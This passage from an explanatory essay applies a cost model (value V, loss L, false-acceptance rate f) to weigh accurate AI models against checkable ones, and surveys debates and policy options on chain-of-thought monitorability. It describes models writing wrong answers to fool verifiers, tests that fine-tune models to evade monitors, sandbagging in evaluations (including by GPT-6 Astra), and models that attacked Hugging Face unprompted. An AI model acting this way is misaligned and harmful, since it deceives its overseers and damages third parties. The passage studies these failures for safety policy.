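The result for the translator depends on a value of f that Kim and Lee did not report. The accurate model makes half as many mistakes as the checkable one, so the translator keeps its advantage at every L if the verifier accepts at most 20% of its wrong answers. At 30%, the checkable model is better when L exceeds 9V.

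### Checking costs and second attempts

If checking costs k, the checkable model beats the unchecked one when L is more than 1.625V + 6.25k. A check that costs a tenth of V raises the threshold from 1.625V to 2.25V. When both models are checked, only the difference in checking cost matters. If a reviewer gets through readable answers faster, so that each costs 0.05V less to check, the threshold falls from 4.5V to 3.25V.

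A company that can ask again after a rejection loses less by choosing the less accurate model. If attempts are independent and equally likely to be right, and the company asks until the verifier accepts an answer, the comparison depends on how many accepted answers are right. The verifier accepts 58% of the checkable model's answers, and 93% of those (54 of 58) are right. It accepts 80% of the answers from the more accurate model, which it checks less reliably, and 90% of those (72 of 80) are right. The checkable model is therefore better at any positive V and L, unless an attempt and its check cost more than about 6.5% of V + L, because it needs 1.7 attempts on average and the accurate model needs 1.25. If the company can ask only once more and attempts cost nothing, the checkable model is better when L exceeds about 2.5V, compared with 4.5V when the company can't ask again.

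This result depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose the checkable model gets some questions right every time and the others wrong every time, while the verifier judges each attempt afresh. A second attempt then raises the share of right answers that get through from 90% to 99%, but also the share of wrong ones from 10% to 19%. The second attempt is worth making only if L is below 1.5V. A company that kept asking until the verifier accepted something would end up using an answer to every question, right or wrong, so the verifier it paid for would filter out nothing. Real models fall between these extremes, so a company should test how often the model resubmits a rejected answer in a form that passes.

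### The rule for abstaining

Engineers faced a similar problem with programs that classify things. A program that reads handwritten postcodes can pass an unclear one to a clerk, which costs more than having the program read it correctly but less than sending the letter to the wrong town. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for when a program should abstain in this way. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the rule as abstaining when the expected cost of answering is higher than the cost of abstaining.

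Let p be the overseer's probability that an answer is right. Using the answer gains V if it is right and loses L if it is wrong, so the overseer should use it only if p is more than L/(V + L). When L is 4V, p must be more than 80%, which is why the unchecked model in the table stops being useful at that point. A verifier helps by changing p. If it accepts an answer from the checkable model, p rises from 60% to 93%, and if it rejects one, p falls to 14%. For the harder-to-read model, p is still 40% after a rejection. If L is below 0.67V, even that model's rejected answers are worth using, so there is no point in checking its answers.

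*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and reports that separate thresholds for different classes worked better on remote-sensing images. An overseer may also need separate thresholds for different subjects, because the small model in Zhang and colleagues' simulations was a useful filter on graduate-level science but not on a harder exam.

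The rule also treats the program's accuracy as fixed, but a developer who trains for checkability changes both the accuracy and the verifier's error rates. An AI may also try to make a wrong answer look right, which isn't a problem with badly written postcodes.

### Average and worst-case false acceptance

The company in the example would probably estimate f by collecting the model's ordinary mistakes and counting how many the verifier accepts. This underestimates f if the model is trying to persuade the verifier. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of honest mistakes but 50% of mistakes written to get past it. If all the checkable model's wrong answers are written to get past the verifier, the company uses 20 wrong answers in every 100 questions. That is as many as with the unchecked model, and the company also uses 26 fewer right answers, so the checkable model is the worse choice whatever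 the value of L.

An overseer who has good reason to think that only a few mistakes are deliberate can use a weighted average of the rates for deliberate and accidental mistakes. If 5% of the wrong answers are written to persuade, the overall rate is 12%, and the first threshold rises only slightly, from 1.625V to 1.71V. But this treats every mistake as equally harmful. Deliberate mistakes would probably be concentrated where they do the most damage, so the expected loss can be unacceptable even when the average f and the average L both look acceptable.

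Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes how testers could look for the worst case. They give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and measure how often it completes the side task without a monitor catching it. In the mildest version, they only tell the model to avoid being caught. They then try to improve the prompt, and after that they fine-tune the model to evade the monitor. Redwood Research considers some training necessary because a model might hold back during the test. These tests produce a range of values for f, and the overseer has to judge which of them fits the intended use.

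### Losses that averages hide

Expected value is a poor guide when the worst losses are rare. Suppose one answer in 100,000 causes $10 million of damage. That averages $100 per question, which would cancel the value of a right answer in the earlier example. A trial of 10,000 questions would have a 90% chance of containing no such answer, so the company would probably leave the loss out of L. A company worth $5 million also couldn't wait for the gains and losses to average out, because the first such answer would bankrupt it.

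The damage may also fall on somebody else, as it did in July 2026, when several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who noted that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. A developer who can find out why a failure occurred has a better chance of preventing the next one. The formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only what a verifier achieves before anyone uses the answer.

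Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 10,000 companies put the same question to the checkable model, each with a 4% chance of using a wrong answer. If their errors were independent, about 400 companies would use a wrong answer, and rarely many more or fewer. If every copy gives the same answer and every verifier judges it the same way, there is a 96% chance that no company uses a wrong answer and a 4% chance that all 10,000 do. The average is 400 in both cases, but an industry that can absorb 400 failures may not survive 10,000 at once.

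Errors also spread when people build on a result. Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 answers, all accepted by the verifier. If each is 93% likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is only 24%. With the translator, an accepted answer is 97% likely to be right, and the chance rises to 58%. When other results depend on an answer, L should include the work of repairing them if the answer is wrong. Repairs take less work where people record what they have assumed, as group theorists did with the classification.

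### Who can afford a large tax

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that losing even 10% of a model's performance to alignment might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. He gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. People then adopted those two competitors more widely, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not be the reason.

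The formula suggests that many users should accept a much larger tax. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers from each. It accepts 40% of the wrong answers from the first model but only 10% from the second, which is easier to read. The first model costs 1 cent per answer and the second costs 10 cents. Over 100 questions, the second model costs $9 more, but the verifier accepts two wrong answers instead of eight. The second model is therefore the better choice if each accepted wrong answer costs the user more than $1.50.

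Customers might still choose the cheaper model, because they can see the price but probably don't know f, and they may not bear the whole loss. If a customer pays only a tenth of the damage from a mistake, the total damage has to reach 45V, instead of 4.5V, before the customer prefers the checkable model to the accurate one with a poor check. A developer that can get the same performance for a tenth of the cost can also spend the savings on a more capable model, which its rivals then have to compete with.

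Leike thinks the case is different for automated alignment research, in which AI systems study how to make other AI systems do what people intend, because these systems don't have to win customers. Suppose the research needed for each new model would cost 1% of that model's development budget before any tax. A tax of 1,000% would add ten times that amount, for a total of 11%. Leike concludes that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on how much work there is.

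The hundredfold case is harder to defend on the same figures, since the research would cost about as much as developing the model. It is more plausible in Leike's other scenario, where researchers need only one solution that works for all later systems. The question is then whether people can raise the money in time. Leike also warns that taxes could compound from one generation of models to the next, and that delay still matters because alignment research has to keep up with the systems it is meant to make safe. The formula also favors accepting the loss in this field because, if developers rely on a wrong answer about how to make a model safe, every later system built on that answer may be unsafe too.

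### What developers have said they will pay

Developers have said more about measuring readable reasoning than about how much capability they would give up for it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), whose authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. In a talk that November, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that most policies in this area involve complex trade-offs, but he saw no significant downside in developing measures of monitorability and using them in decisions about training and release.

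OpenAI came closer to stating an acceptable loss in December 2025, when it published its measurements of the monitorability tax. OpenAI wrote that it "may become necessary to pay such a tax" to deploy later models safely. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers publish monitorability evaluations and, "all else equal", not train chains of thought to look nice. That condition is seldom met when readable reasoning costs money, so a developer could follow this advice without ever accepting a loss.

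The question became urgent in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used a technique called *recurrent depth* in GPT-6 Astra. A model with recurrent depth runs its internal state through some of the same layers more than once, so it can do more reasoning before it produces any text. Kahn reports that the technique can make a model considerably cheaper to run. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few "redlines".

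Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought. The one figure he gave in support was that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that depth is how far a model can take its reasoning in a single step. If Astra can go at most twice as far as GPT-4, a model from 2023, it should still have to write down much of its working on hard problems.

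This is some reassurance about the design, but less about the model. A better-trained model may be able to do more within the same limit on depth, and in AISI's tests Astra solved far harder problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could. Some critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the reasoning at all. Hashim describes a view that no company should take even a small step of this kind, to establish a norm against trading monitorability for performance. On that view, a calculation for one model leaves out the largest harm, which is the effect on other companies' behavior.

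A few days later, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, acknowledged that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, and wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers agreed on shared safety standards, and wanted outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards. A slowdown gives up much more than a 10% tax does, but Pachocki did not say how unmonitorable a model would have to be before OpenAI stopped.

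To fill this gap, Redwood Research asks each company to publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability, including which test results would justify an architecture that allows more hidden reasoning. It also wants outside experts to check the evidence regularly, perhaps every six months, and to cover internal prototypes as well as released models, because a company can abandon a prototype more easily than a finished product.

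### What governments could require

Government action up to late 2026 has mostly concerned information. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that under the EU's code of practice, developers file their reporting on monitorability with the EU's AI Office. This lets the regulator see how monitorable a model is, but doesn't in itself oblige the developer to give up any performance. In Britain, AISI has tested models and urged developers to preserve the forms of oversight they have.

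In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo treat keeping AI reasoning readable as a coordination problem. Every developer might be better off if all of them did it, but each may fear that its rivals won't. The remedy depends on how much developers lose by keeping reasoning readable. If they lose little, they might keep a voluntary agreement. If they lose more, a government could require monitorable reasoning in advanced models or refuse to buy models without it. If developers would respond by moving abroad, governments might need a treaty. Delaney and colleagues recommend setting up ways to verify compliance now, since all of these measures would need them.

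Nobody knows how large the tax is, because no model that reasons without text has yet overtaken the best models that reason in text. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a forum post by one of the report's co-authors, describes an informal survey of technical AI safety researchers. Their median estimate was that unreadable reasoning would be ten times as efficient as readable reasoning by the time AI reaches human level, though their answers varied enormously. The post suggests that coordination would probably fail if the advantage were more than about threefold. In Leike's terms, a threefold advantage is a tax of 200% and a tenfold advantage is a tax of 900%, both far above the 10% he thought might be too much for a competitive market.

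In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) reject trading people's ability to scrutinise AI for greater capability, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Their position makes most sense where the people at risk have no say in the decision. A company may reasonably gamble with its own money, but it has much less right to accept a larger f on behalf of strangers whose computers its agents might attack.

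*On keeping chains of thought monitorable* warns that if developers agreed to keep AI reasoning readable and abandoned the agreement after a few years, they could apply a large stock of computing power to the newly permitted designs all at once. Capabilities might then jump suddenly, which could be more dangerous than a gradual change. But a few years of readable reasoning would let researchers study the models and use them for safety work while they could still follow that reasoning. The post leans towards preserving readable reasoning but leaves the question open.

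A requirement could also delay useful models. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI systems, though he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. If a less readable model could find and fix weaknesses in critical computer systems before attackers used them, V would be very large. But L would also be large, because a model that can secure those systems can probably also break into them.

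Another objection is that a ban on particular designs would miss much of the problem. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some architecture changes help models reason without writing, and that ordinary improvement in predicting text does too. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. A developer could therefore obey a ban on hidden reasoning and still produce a model harder to monitor. A rule that rewarded readable text could make monitoring worse if developers met it by training models to write reasoning that looks good.

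*What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes avoiding this by regulating the result. Testers would try to get the model to fool its monitor, and the developer could not train larger models as long as the testers succeeded. To continue, the developer could undo whatever made the chain of thought less readable, or build a better monitor, including one that reads the model's internal states. In the formula's terms, the rule would limit the worst-case f and let each developer meet the limit in whatever way loses the least. The rule would also depend heavily on the testers, because a model that deliberately did badly when they told it to evade the monitor would pass. GPT-6 Astra has already shown that it can underperform in evaluations without being detected.
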